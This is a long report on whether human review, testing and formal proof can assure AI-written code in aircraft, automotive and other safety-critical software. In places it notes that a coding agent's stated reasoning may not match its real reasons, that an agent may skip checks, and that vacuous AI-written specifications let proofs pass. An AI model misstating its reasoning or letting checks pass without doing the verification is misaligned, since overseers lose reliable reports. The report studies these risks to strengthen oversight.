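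People who had to type the correct figure objected less often, so they accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to object (a higher decision criterion) without much changing their ability to tell right figures from wrong ones (sensitivity). That shift would be undesirable in reviewing a brake controller's software, where missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm.

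Ordinary code review has a similar imbalance, because a reviewer can approve a change with one click but usually has to explain an objection in writing and perhaps argue with the author. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the output and another correct it. This is easy with a coding agent, since the reviewer could mark a line as doubtful and leave the agent to explain or repair it. A team could also make approval harder by requiring a note of what the reviewer checked. The experiment did not test such a rule, and reviewers could satisfy it by pasting the same sentence every time.

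Two other treatments had no meaningful effect. The AI's first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the other half, but this did not change how people judged the remaining seven. Showing reviewers a few bad changes at the start of a session may therefore do little to keep them alert. Offering the most accurate tenth of participants a £0.75 bonus did not help either, though the bonus was small and most people had no chance of winning it.

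Participants' attitudes mattered more. Those who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall. More than half of the participants had not taken that survey, and a team can't easily choose its reviewers by attitude, so this finding is hard to turn into a measure.

The type of error mattered most. People caught 82% of the errors that resembled typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. The study had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it cannot show how many errors people would have missed anyway. The participants also had no special knowledge of emissions. Professional reviewers would know the rules better, but the rules they work with would also be harder.

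### Labels, prompts and smaller changes

People who were told that an AI wrote the code looked at it longer in an experiment by Khojah and colleagues and repaired it better in one by Tang and colleagues. Neither team measured whether independent reviewers caught more faults. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which open-source projects that adopted policies on AI use saw more disclosure and more extensive discussion in review, but these also measure activity rather than faults found.

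Labeling AI-written code takes little effort, but the labels become less useful as such code becomes normal. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests carried an AI label by April 2026, so the label was almost no help in deciding which changes to read closely. Showing reviewers the prompt gives them more information, because it differs for each change and describes what the developer wanted. But if the developer misread the requirement, the prompt and the code will contain the same mistake, so in safety-critical work reviewers should see the written requirement as well as the prompt.

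Smaller changes are meant to help reviewers understand what they approve. Respondents to the survey by Rahman and colleagues said limited change size was one of their main reasons for trusting an AI-authored pull request. A tool can divide an agent's work into "chunks", each the smallest set of edits that can be applied together without breaking the program or its tests. The reviewer then sees related edits together, even when they are in different files.

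Splitting a change leaves the same amount of code to review and could make some faults harder to find. The shuttle's unit fault would be easy to miss if one chunk read the sensor and another compared the reading with the limit. Splitting also lowers the share of changes that contain a fault. If 10 of 100 changes are faulty and a tool divides each change into five, the share falls from 10% to 2% (10 of 500). If the prevalence effect applies to code review, reviewers might then miss a larger share of the faults, which would offset some of the gain from easier reading.

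A rate limit caps the amount of code that a developer or agent can submit, which directly addresses reviewers' lack of time. The case for it is based on arithmetic rather than experiments. The ten-person team in the earlier capacity calculation could read 39% of its April 2026 code, so a limit that matched its reading capacity would have held back the other 61%. Few companies that bought AI tools to double their output would accept that, but a safety-critical project may have to, because without a limit the same code would enter the codebase unread.

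### Review depth set by risk

Reviewers who can't read everything carefully can focus on the code where a fault is most likely or would do the most damage. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, worked with practitioners to design a tool for this. In a workshop, 17 people who had reviewed AI-generated changes listed their difficulties, and trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous" problems. Their main complaint was that agents present low-confidence and high-confidence code in the same way, so reviewers feel they have to read every line.

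Seven participants returned to sketch solutions, which the researchers turned into a three-level prototype. The reviewer starts with an overview of the whole change, including diagrams and a guided explanation. The next level shows the risk of each file and line, and a separate AI "judge" marks possible problems with red, yellow or green lights. At the last level, the reviewer reads the code in chunks, each linked to the relevant part of the prompt and to the agent's recorded reasoning. That record can be misleading, because the agent's stated reason for a choice may not be the real one.

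Heander and colleagues then surveyed practitioners who had watched an animated demonstration. They received 97 responses but discarded 54 that appeared to have come from AI models. The remaining 43 respondents rated the three levels between 3.50 and 3.91 out of 5, with chunks the most popular, and 63% expected the tool to reduce their reviewing effort. Nobody used the tool for a real review, and about a third of the respondents had taken part in the workshops. The survey therefore shows that developers like the idea, but not that the tool would help them find more faults.

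Whether reviewers find more faults when a tool directs their attention to risky code depends on how accurately the tool predicts risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a week's changes contain 100 faults and that reviewers who read everything with equal attention find 40. A tool then marks a small part of the code as risky. Reviewers read that part carefully and find 80% of its faults, but they skim the rest and find only 30%. If the marked part contains 60 of the faults, they find 48 there and 12 elsewhere, for a total of 60. If it contains only 10, they find 8 there and 27 elsewhere, for a total of 35, which is fewer than the original 40. Even in the first case, they find only 12 of the 40 faults in unmarked code, compared with 16 if they had read everything equally.

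The practitioners proposed to estimate risk from history, treating files and lines that rarely change as riskier to edit. This seems sensible for an old brake controller whose core code has been stable for years, but it is little help with new files. A safety-critical project can better start from its hazard analysis, which identifies the parts of the software that could hurt someone. Using the AI judge calls for more caution, because a green light could lead reviewers to make omission errors. Heander and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's verdicts also come from a language model, and recommend that the tool present them as probabilities.

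### Planted faults

Airport X-ray screeners search for threats that almost never appear. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system to keep them searching, which adds recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to images of passengers' bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was artificial. The system makes threats seem more common, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever receive, and measures how many threats they find. Under European Union rules, many airports send screeners who score too low for retraining, and those screeners must pass a test before returning to work. At the airport in the study, screeners found 88% of the artificial threats on average.

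Experiments suggest that planted targets can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for a letter T that appeared in a tenth of the displays. They found more of these rare Ts when the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T through the session, and false alarms remained rare. In another experiment, the students searched for both Ts and Os, and planting only Ts did not make them better at finding Os.

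Eye tracking indicated that the students missed fewer targets because their eyes landed on more of them, but they were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it. If code review works the same way, planting code with missing null checks would lead reviewers to look for null checks but would not help them find timing faults or flaws they can't recognise. The planted faults would therefore need to cover each kind of fault that matters. Searching for letters is also far simpler than reading code, so the benefit might be smaller in code review.

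Planting enough faults to make them seem more common takes reviewers' time. If 1% of changes are faulty, a team would have to add about 100 faulty changes to every 1,000 real ones to raise the share to 10%, which gives reviewers 10% more changes to check. The team would also need to record every planted fault and block it automatically after the review, because a planted fault that reached the product would be as dangerous as a real one.

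### Estimating the faults that remain

Planted faults can also help estimate how many real faults reviewers have missed. Software engineers call this error seeding, a method usually credited to Harlan Mills of IBM, who proposed it in the early 1970s. Biologists use much the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from the share of marked fish in a catch.

Suppose a team plants S faults and reviewers find s of them, along with n real ones. If reviewers find the same share of real faults as of planted ones, then s/S is roughly equal to n/N, where N is the total number of real faults. Rearranging gives

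N ≈ n × S / s

and the number of real faults still in the code is about

n × (S − s) / s

If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted faults and 30 real ones, the code originally had about 40 real faults, and about 10 remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%, which would leave between 3 and 29 real faults.

The larger problem is that the formula assumes planted and real faults are equally hard to find. Suppose a team plants 100 SQL injections in code that has 100 missing range checks. At the detection rates from the earlier experiment with those two flaws, reviewers would find 65 of the planted faults and 21 of the real ones. The formula would estimate that 11 real faults remained, but the actual number would be 79.

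The airport system has a similar weakness. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate a sample of 600 images with projected threats. After correcting for how they chose the sample, the researchers found that 34% of images looked unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through a shoe or lay where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65% for images of loose items in trays and 8% for images of bags. Screeners may learn to spot the artificial images, and their scores would then overstate how well they find real weapons.

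A fault that someone inserts into code by hand may look out of place. Real past faults are more convincing. A company could return some of its own past changes to the review queue, choosing ones that introduced confirmed bugs, like those in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. This would still leave out the faults that are hardest to find, because a company can reuse only those that somebody eventually found.

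The formula is also unreliable when real faults are very rare. If reviewers find no real faults, its estimate is zero, however many planted faults they missed. For example, if two real faults exist and reviewers have a 40% chance of finding each, they will miss both 36% of the time, and the estimate will wrongly be zero. For software that is already good, planted faults are more useful for measuring the detection rate than for estimating how many real faults remain.

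A test of reviewers should include sound changes as well as planted defects, so that it also measures false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers with 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes. Automated checks stopped some of the defects, and 47 reached the AI reviewer. The model that caught the most found 46 of them, but it also rejected 40 of the 69 sound changes. The researchers had another model check its reasons for the 46 correct rejections, and in 44 cases it had named the planted defect. A test of human reviewers needs the same check, because a reviewer may reject a faulty change over a variable name without noticing the fault.

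### A checking tool in an automotive pilot

Developers can also run automated checks themselves instead of relying on the agent to do so. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant built for AUMOVIO, which makes automotive software. It has separate tools to generate code, edit it and verify it against rules based on automotive coding standards. Developers can run the verification tool on any code at any time. The researchers reason that an agent may skip a check, and that the model that wrote the code is poorly suited to decide whether that code needs checking.

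Nine AUMOVIO developers volunteered to use the assistant for two weeks on their own production projects and then answered a survey. They named the verification tool as their most-used tool more often than either of the other two, and some also ran it on human-written code. One of the nine said that the assistant's code always followed the standards, and five said that it did most of the time.

The pilot's headline result is weaker than it sounds. The developers could name more than one tool, and they chose verification four times, generation three times and editing three times. Ten choices cannot divide more evenly among three tools, so this is the split one would expect if all three were equally popular. The developers also answered from memory, because the researchers did not record how often anyone used each tool. Zinovyeva and colleagues acknowledge that only large gaps are informative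 with nine respondents.

A pilot of this size can show that a tool works in a real project and reveal uses and problems its designers did not expect. Eight of the nine developers found the assistant easy to integrate, and their use of verification on human-written code suggests that it met a need beyond checking the AI. But if none of nine people has a particular problem, that is weak evidence that the problem is rare. Even if a problem affected 28% of developers, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the nine had it.

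A tool like this can also give false confidence. The researchers scored code with simple pattern checks based on the same rules, and AUMOVIO's own production code in C had more violations per function than the generated code (2.45 against 1.22 for the best model on the coding rules). This is probably because code scores better on these checks when it includes visible precautions, such as testing for a null pointer in every function. Human engineers often leave out that test when another part of the program guarantees that the pointer is valid. Unlike a formal proof, a pattern check can't establish whether that guarantee exists, and a function can pass every check and still be wrong.

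The pilot did not measure whether developers found more faults with the tool or read the code less carefully after it reported no violations. AUMOVIO could test this by planting faults that the rules don't cover and comparing how many of them developers catch with and without the tool. The test would need many more than nine people, or much longer than two weeks.

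## How much a safety argument can rest on human review

A manufacturer that relies on human review has to persuade an assessor that the review is good enough, although nobody has measured how many faults its reviewers would catch. Safety standards for aircraft and cars, which govern much of that argument, let engineers use a tool that makes mistakes if later steps catch them. When the tool is a coding agent, one of those steps is usually a person reading the code.

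### The rule for aircraft software

Most developers of airborne software follow DO-178C, guidance published in 2011 by the US aviation standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. A 2017 circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, recognises it as one way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. Each piece of software has a level based on how bad the consequences of a failure could be. At level A a failure could be catastrophic, and at level D its effects would be minor. The developer must satisfy every objective for the software's level, and level A has 71.

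Section 12.2 of DO-178C requires a project to qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates one of the standard's processes, unless somebody verifies the tool's output. According to the *DO-330 Introduction* by AFuzion, a company that trains avionics developers, this verification has to follow the standard's own verification process, so a quick look at the output would not count.

A companion document, DO-330, describes what qualification involves and sets out five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The required level depends on the software level and on what the project uses the tool for (Pothon, 2013, *DO-330/ED-215*).

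| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software, and could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks something, and the result also justifies cutting back other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks something, with no further savings | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A coding agent produces part of the software, so on level A software it would need TQL-1. According to the testing company Rapita Systems, TQL-1 is almost as rigorous as the standard's requirements for level A software itself. Even at TQL-4, the tool's developer must write requirements that describe all of its functions and verify the tool against them. Nobody could write such requirements for a language model, which gets its behaviour from training and may answer the same request differently each time. Qualification is also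 tied to a specific application, as *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) points out. A manufacturer that moved to a new model every few months would probably have to repeat the qualification each time.

An unqualified agent is therefore acceptable only because its output is verified. Engineers have long treated compilers, which translate source code into the instructions a processor runs, the same way, rarely qualifying them and testing the compiled program instead. But compiler errors are rare and mostly unrelated to the meaning of the requirements, while an agent can misunderstand what the software is for.

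Pothon describes one of the main principles of DO-178C as requiring several verification filters, so that an error that gets through one may be stopped by the next. A reviewer must confirm, among other things, that the source code meets its detailed requirements, fits the design and follows a coding standard. Tools can replace only the parts of this review that they check. If a qualified code checker confirms that the code follows the coding standard, the project gets credit only for that objective.

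Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five chatbots for programs that fully complied with MISRA C++, a set of rules for safer C++ code. The programs were 52 to 69 lines long and contained 13 to 67 violations each. Umer concluded that such code needs thorough manual review or a static analysis tool before anyone uses it in safety-critical work. The models date from early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Either remedy would catch most broken coding rules, but a static analysis tool would miss a wrong speed limit in code that follows the rules, so the two are not interchangeable.

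### What testing and coverage add

Review does not have to catch every error, because DO-178C also requires tests derived from the requirements and an analysis of how much of the code those tests exercise. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome on its own.

In the earlier shuttle bus example, the agent's code applies the brakes when the speed reading is above 30. However, the sensor reports metres per second, and the requirement is to brake at 30 km/h as well as above it. One test with a reading of 29 and another with 31 fully exercise that comparison, even by the level A criterion, but they expose neither fault. Coverage analysis can reveal code that no test has exercised, but not a wrong number or a missing check.

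Tests derived from the requirement do better. DO-178C calls for testing boundary values, so a tester would try exactly 30 km/h and find the boundary fault. A test with the real sensor attached would also expose the unit fault. Testing complements review well because neither test depends on anyone spotting the error in the code. It protects less if the agent that wrote the code also writes the tests.

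The time needed to write tests creates a strong temptation to let an AI agent write them as well as the code. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) reports that developing tests against detailed requirements takes an average of two days per function. At that rate, 2,000 functions would take 4,000 working days, or about 18 years of one person's time. An agent can write the functions quickly, but this saves limited time if people still write all the tests.

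### The rule for cars

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, classifies tools in two ways. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction of the tool could not introduce an error into a safety-related product or hide an existing one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if there is high confidence that the project will prevent or detect the tool's wrong output, TD2 if the confidence is medium, and TD3 otherwise. Together, the two classifications determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

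| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At the other two levels, the project has to justify its trust in the tool. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) lists the ways to do this: developing the tool to a safety standard, validating it with tests, evaluating its development process, or pointing to a record of successful use.

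An agent that writes brake software can clearly affect safety, so it is TI2. The team could argue in its safety documents that a wrong output is very likely to be caught, because a second engineer reviews every change and tests follow. If the assessor agrees, the agent is TD1 and therefore TCL1, and the team never has to show that the agent itself is reliable. The safety argument then depends on the reviewers' detection rate instead of tool qualification.

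ISO 26262 gives no number for the "high degree of confidence" that TD1 requires. In one experiment, reviewers found 21% of missing range checks, which would not justify that confidence. Even Fagan's inspectors at IBM, who found 82% of the known errors, left almost a fifth for later testing. A claim of TD1 is therefore plausible only if tests also catch a large share of the errors. It would also be more honest to make the claim separately for each kind of error. Code that does not compile is certain to be found, and a mishandled corner case has a fair chance of being found, but a misread unit might deserve TD3 if the agent writes both the code and the tests.

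The same reasoning applies to an AI reviewer or a checking tool, since a malfunction in either could hide an error. If a team relaxes human review because an AI reviewer finds most bugs, its safety argument depends on that reviewer, and the team must classify it as well.

### Independence

DO-178C requires independence for 30 of its 71 objectives at level A. For verification, a tool can take the place of the independent person. At levels A and B, the check that source code meets its detailed requirements must be independent. The standard also expects someone who did not write the code to write the tests for its detailed requirements.

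These rules assume that a person wrote the code. If one engineer prompts an agent for a function and another prompts the same agent for its tests, the project may comply with the wording of the rules because two people took part, but the agent could have put the same misreading into both. Until the standards address this, the safest interpretation is to treat everything from one model as the work of one developer.

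ISO 26262 sets levels of independence for the reviews, audits and assessments that confirm a product's safety. Depending on the risk, they require a different person, someone from a different team, or someone from a different department or organisation. This protects assessors against pressure from managers who want to launch the car, but it does less to prevent honest mistakes that anyone would make. Two people in different companies can both overlook the same missing line, so organisational independence does not guarantee that their errors are statistically independent.

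### Two checkers who miss the same faults

Nuclear engineers can estimate how much a second check helps by using the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann described in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. THERP estimates the probability that a person fails at a task, then raises that probability if an earlier failure makes another more likely. It defines five degrees of dependence between failures, each with a formula.

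Let p be the probability that a checker working alone misses a fault. The table gives the probability that a second checker misses a fault that the first has already missed. The last two columns assume that p = 0.1, that 20 faults are spread over 2,000 functions, and that the first checker misses two of those faults.

| Dependence | Second checker's probability of a miss | With p = 0.1 | Faults that pass both |
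|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.29 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With high dependence, the second checker's probability of a miss is halfway between its independent value and 1, or (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55. On average, 1.1 faults get through, compared with 0.2 for independent checkers. A team that assumed independence when dependence was high would underestimate its remaining faults by a factor of 5.5. The second check is still worthwhile because it catches almost half of the faults the first one missed.

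Swain and Guttmann based the formulas largely on their own judgement, with control room operators in mind. In code review, two reviewers' errors may be dependent because the second reviewer sees the first one's approval, or because both read the same summary from the agent and trust the same passing tests. In Skitka's flight simulator study, pairs made as many errors as people working alone, which would be complete dependence, though the partners worked at the same time and from the same screen.

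Reviewers who never communicate can also make highly dependent errors if some faults are harder to see than others. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard faults, each reviewer missed half of the faults overall, but the second missed 82% of those the first had missed. The THERP formula for high dependence gives 75% when p is 0.5. Physically separating the reviewers would not have changed the result, but having the second use a different method might have, such as working out from the requirement what the code should do before reading it.

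The value of 0.1 for p is also optimistic. At the 79% miss rate for the missing range check, one checker would miss 15.8 of 20 such faults, two independent checkers would miss 12.5, and two highly dependent checkers would miss 14.1. Adding another checker helps little when each is likely to miss the fault, however dependent they are.

These numbers are illustrative, and no project could put them into a certification file as its software's failure rate. DO-178C does not assign software a probability of failure, so reaching level A does not establish a failure rate per flight hour. Hardware parts wear out at measurable rates, whereas a fault in the code causes the same failure whenever the right conditions occur. The standards therefore require evidence about how people built and checked the software. The calculation is useful for comparing ways of arranging the checks, and it shows how much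 depends on an assumption of independence that projects rarely test.

### Whether review can carry the load

In *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument* (2026), the programmer Thomas Depierre argues that review cannot make AI-written code safe to use at speed. Depierre starts from the familiar limits of 400 lines and one hour per review session, and estimates that a developer has time for 10 to 40 sessions a week. By this estimate, a developer can review a few thousand lines a day at best, and more realistically under a thousand. How much the user can read would then limit the output of any AI assistant.

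At the company that doubled its output, the average developer changed about 2,900 lines a week in April 2026. Reading that much code at Depierre's rate takes a little over seven hours, which fits within the cap even at the low estimate of ten sessions a week. The company's reviewers fell behind because they had other work and weren't required to read everything, and a company could change both.

Depierre's argument is stronger for software that can injure people, which the essay does not cover. Depierre explicitly sets aside formal inspection by a committee as more than AI assistants need. At about 80 person-hours per thousand lines, such an inspection of one developer's week of changes would take about 230 person-hours. Reorganising the working day cannot free up that much time, so a safety-critical project has to produce less code or find another way to check it.

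Addy Osmani, a software engineer who writes about working with coding agents, is more hopeful. In *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026), he calls review "the most leveraged skill in software right now", because code has become easy to write but is still hard to be confident in. Osmani does not claim that people can read everything, and uses AI tools to sort incoming pull requests. He argues that how closely to review a change should depend on how much damage it would do if it failed, how long the code will be in use, and how many people need to understand it.

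Osmani also reports data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As teams adopted more AI, the ratio of incidents to pull requests rose by 242.7%, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Teams with mature practices fared no better. The company that doubled its output saw no such deterioration, though researchers there could measure only reverts and follow-up fixes. Osmani acknowledges that Faros sells products in this market, and teams that adopted more AI may have differed in other ways. The finding about mature teams is still relevant to safety, because an aircraft or medical device manufacturer might expect its established procedures to protect it.

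For ordinary software, the two positions are compatible because a team can read the dangerous changes carefully and accept some risk on the rest. This mostly doesn't work for a brake controller, where a fault in almost any part could hurt someone, the code may stay in use for twenty years, and many engineers must understand it. Under Osmani's rule, nearly everything then needs close review, and there are again too few hours to do it. Isolating the less critical functions, so that a fault in the diagnostic log cannot reach the brakes, would reduce the amount of code that needs the closest reading.

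### Proof as a substitute for reading code

A third position is that people should check the description of what the software must do and let a machine check the code. In formal verification, an engineer or an AI model writes a specification, which is a precise statement of the required behaviour, and a mathematical proof that the code meets it for every allowed input. A small program then checks each step of the proof, and its result does not depend on how convincing the code looks or how much code is waiting for review.

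Formal proofs used to be too expensive for most projects, but AI models now write them. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), or a billion according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). Even 180 million lines would take one person about 225 working years to read at 400 lines an hour. Nobody needs to read them, because the kernel of a system called Rocq checks the proofs.

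The proofs cover less than the headline may suggest. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they concern 239 small test programs built from the libraries. Each proof shows that the program will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It assumes a single-threaded program, a fixed memory budget and a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. The proofs apply to the compiled program, so they would also expose errors the compiler introduced. But "does not crash" is a property every program should have, and it can be specified without studying a particular product. An infusion pump could have this property and still deliver ten times the prescribed dose.

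Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to prove more specific properties of control software with a system called FORGE. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 writes a controller in Java from a list of numbered requirements. FORGE then translates the Java into three formal models, and a different tool checks each one. Dafny checks that individual steps meet their contracts, FDR4 searches for states in which the controller gets stuck or loops forever, and Isabelle proves properties of the whole set of transitions. When a check fails, FORGE writes an instruction for the next attempt that describes the failure in terms of the Java code, so the developer never has to read the formal models.

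The researchers tested FORGE on a small ground robot, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle and a robot that looks for gas leaks, which had 23, 51 and 81 requirements respectively. None of the 30 programs the model wrote in a single pass satisfied all three tools. With feedback, all 15 runs succeeded within two or three attempts. In another 15 runs, the model saw compiler errors and other early problems but no results from the three tools, and every final program failed at least one of them. Feedback from the proofs therefore led the model to fix problems that compiling did not reveal. However, the programs were only 221 to 618 lines long, and a reviewer could read the longest in under two hours at the Smart Bear rate.

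The most important limit is that FORGE derives Dafny's contracts from the Java code, so they describe the transitions that the AI model wrote. If the AI model had misread a distance in metres as one in feet, the contract would presumably contain the same mistake and the proof would succeed. FORGE checks that each requirement has some corresponding code, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this finds missing implementations, not incorrect ones. No one has qualified the chain of translations from Java to the formal models, and a proof about a formal model applies to the program only to the extent that the two match. The researchers describe the result as evidence for an assurance engineer to examine, and say that certification would still need, among other things, independence and validation of the requirements.

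Proof fits the logic of the aviation standard well. The language model can remain unqualified if a qualified tool verifies its output, and a proof checker is a much better candidate for qualification than a language model. It is comparatively small, it gives the same answer each time, and its developers can specify exactly what it should do. A project that used the proof to justify cutting other checks would need to qualify the checker at TQL-4 for level A and B software. DO-178C has a supplement for formal methods, but the FAA does not allow projects to use it on its own, so the safety argument still needs tests and human judgement about the requirements.

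### Reading specifications

If a proof covers the code, the remaining danger is a wrong specification. In the earlier example with 50 faulty changes, the agent's tests missed three coding errors and 20 misread requirements. Perfect proofs against the agent's own specification would catch the coding errors but not the misread requirements.

Researchers have found many "verified" programs about which very little was proved. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce another team's method, in which a model writes programs in Dafny. On one set of short tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, which states what must be true when a function finishes, so the verifier had no claim about the result to check. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification. That figure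 understates the share with useful proofs, because a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference, but at most 5.3% of the accepted programs had anything proved about their result.

The paper's system makes every program refer to its specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. The most likely cause is a specification that was too weak or wrong, although errors in the tests or in the translation to another language could also have contributed. The paper's simplest example is a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification requires only a result of zero or more, so a function that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

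FORGE had a similar problem at first. Its templates sometimes generated the claim "true", which any verifier accepts, so the researchers had to strengthen the templates and add a check for empty claims. Mathematicians have raised the same concern. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn that an AI translating a written proof into a formal language can change its meaning so that the checker accepts it, and they give examples where the two versions do not match. The formal theorem may still be true, but it is no evidence for the written argument.

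Automation bias may carry over from code to specifications, but no published experiment seems to have measured how many wrong specifications people accept, with or without a proof attached. The conditions look similar for both. An AI-written specification is as fluent as AI-written code, and a missing clause is as hard to notice as a missing line. The word "verified" also gives reviewers more reason to stop checking than an agent's summary does, because it is true in the narrow sense that the code meets its specification. Someone who has seen it on a hundred sound modules could easily stop reading the specifications.

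The remaining errors are also the type that people find hardest to catch. In the experiment with greenhouse gas figures, people missed most of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. A specification that swaps the fuel reserves for jets and piston-engined aircraft looks complete, and a program could satisfy it. Only a reader who knows the aviation rule, or looks it up, would notice the mistake.

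Reviewing specifications instead of code may give people less to read, but the saving is smaller than one might hope. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* notes that a full specification of even a sorting function is long, that a formal description of the C language is very long, and that such specifications have bugs, much as programs do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that the difficulty has moved to specifications, models and assumptions as proofs have become easier to produce. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it fits what Vempaty and colleagues measured.

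Writing a specification can also reveal mistakes before any code exists. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes engineers who began to formalise a blockchain's balance rules when they had only a design document, and found the first bug within weeks. Their first proof was about a model of the rules, and they later proved that the real C++ function matched the model. The engineers had to decide what the system should do, a decision that someone who approves an AI's specification never makes.

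A project can get some of that benefit by having a person write the specification from the hazard analysis before the agent sees the task. If the agent has to write it, the project can use a check described by Vempaty and colleagues that does not depend on careful reading. An engineer collects pairs of inputs and outputs, some known to be right and some known to be wrong, and a program tests whether the specification accepts the right pairs and rejects the wrong ones. For the shuttle, one wrong pair would be a sensor reading of 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, with the brakes off. The agent's specification, which requires the brakes to be on when the reading is above 30, would accept that pair, revealing the unit error. The engineer needs to know shuttles and the sensor's manual, but does not need to read formal notation.
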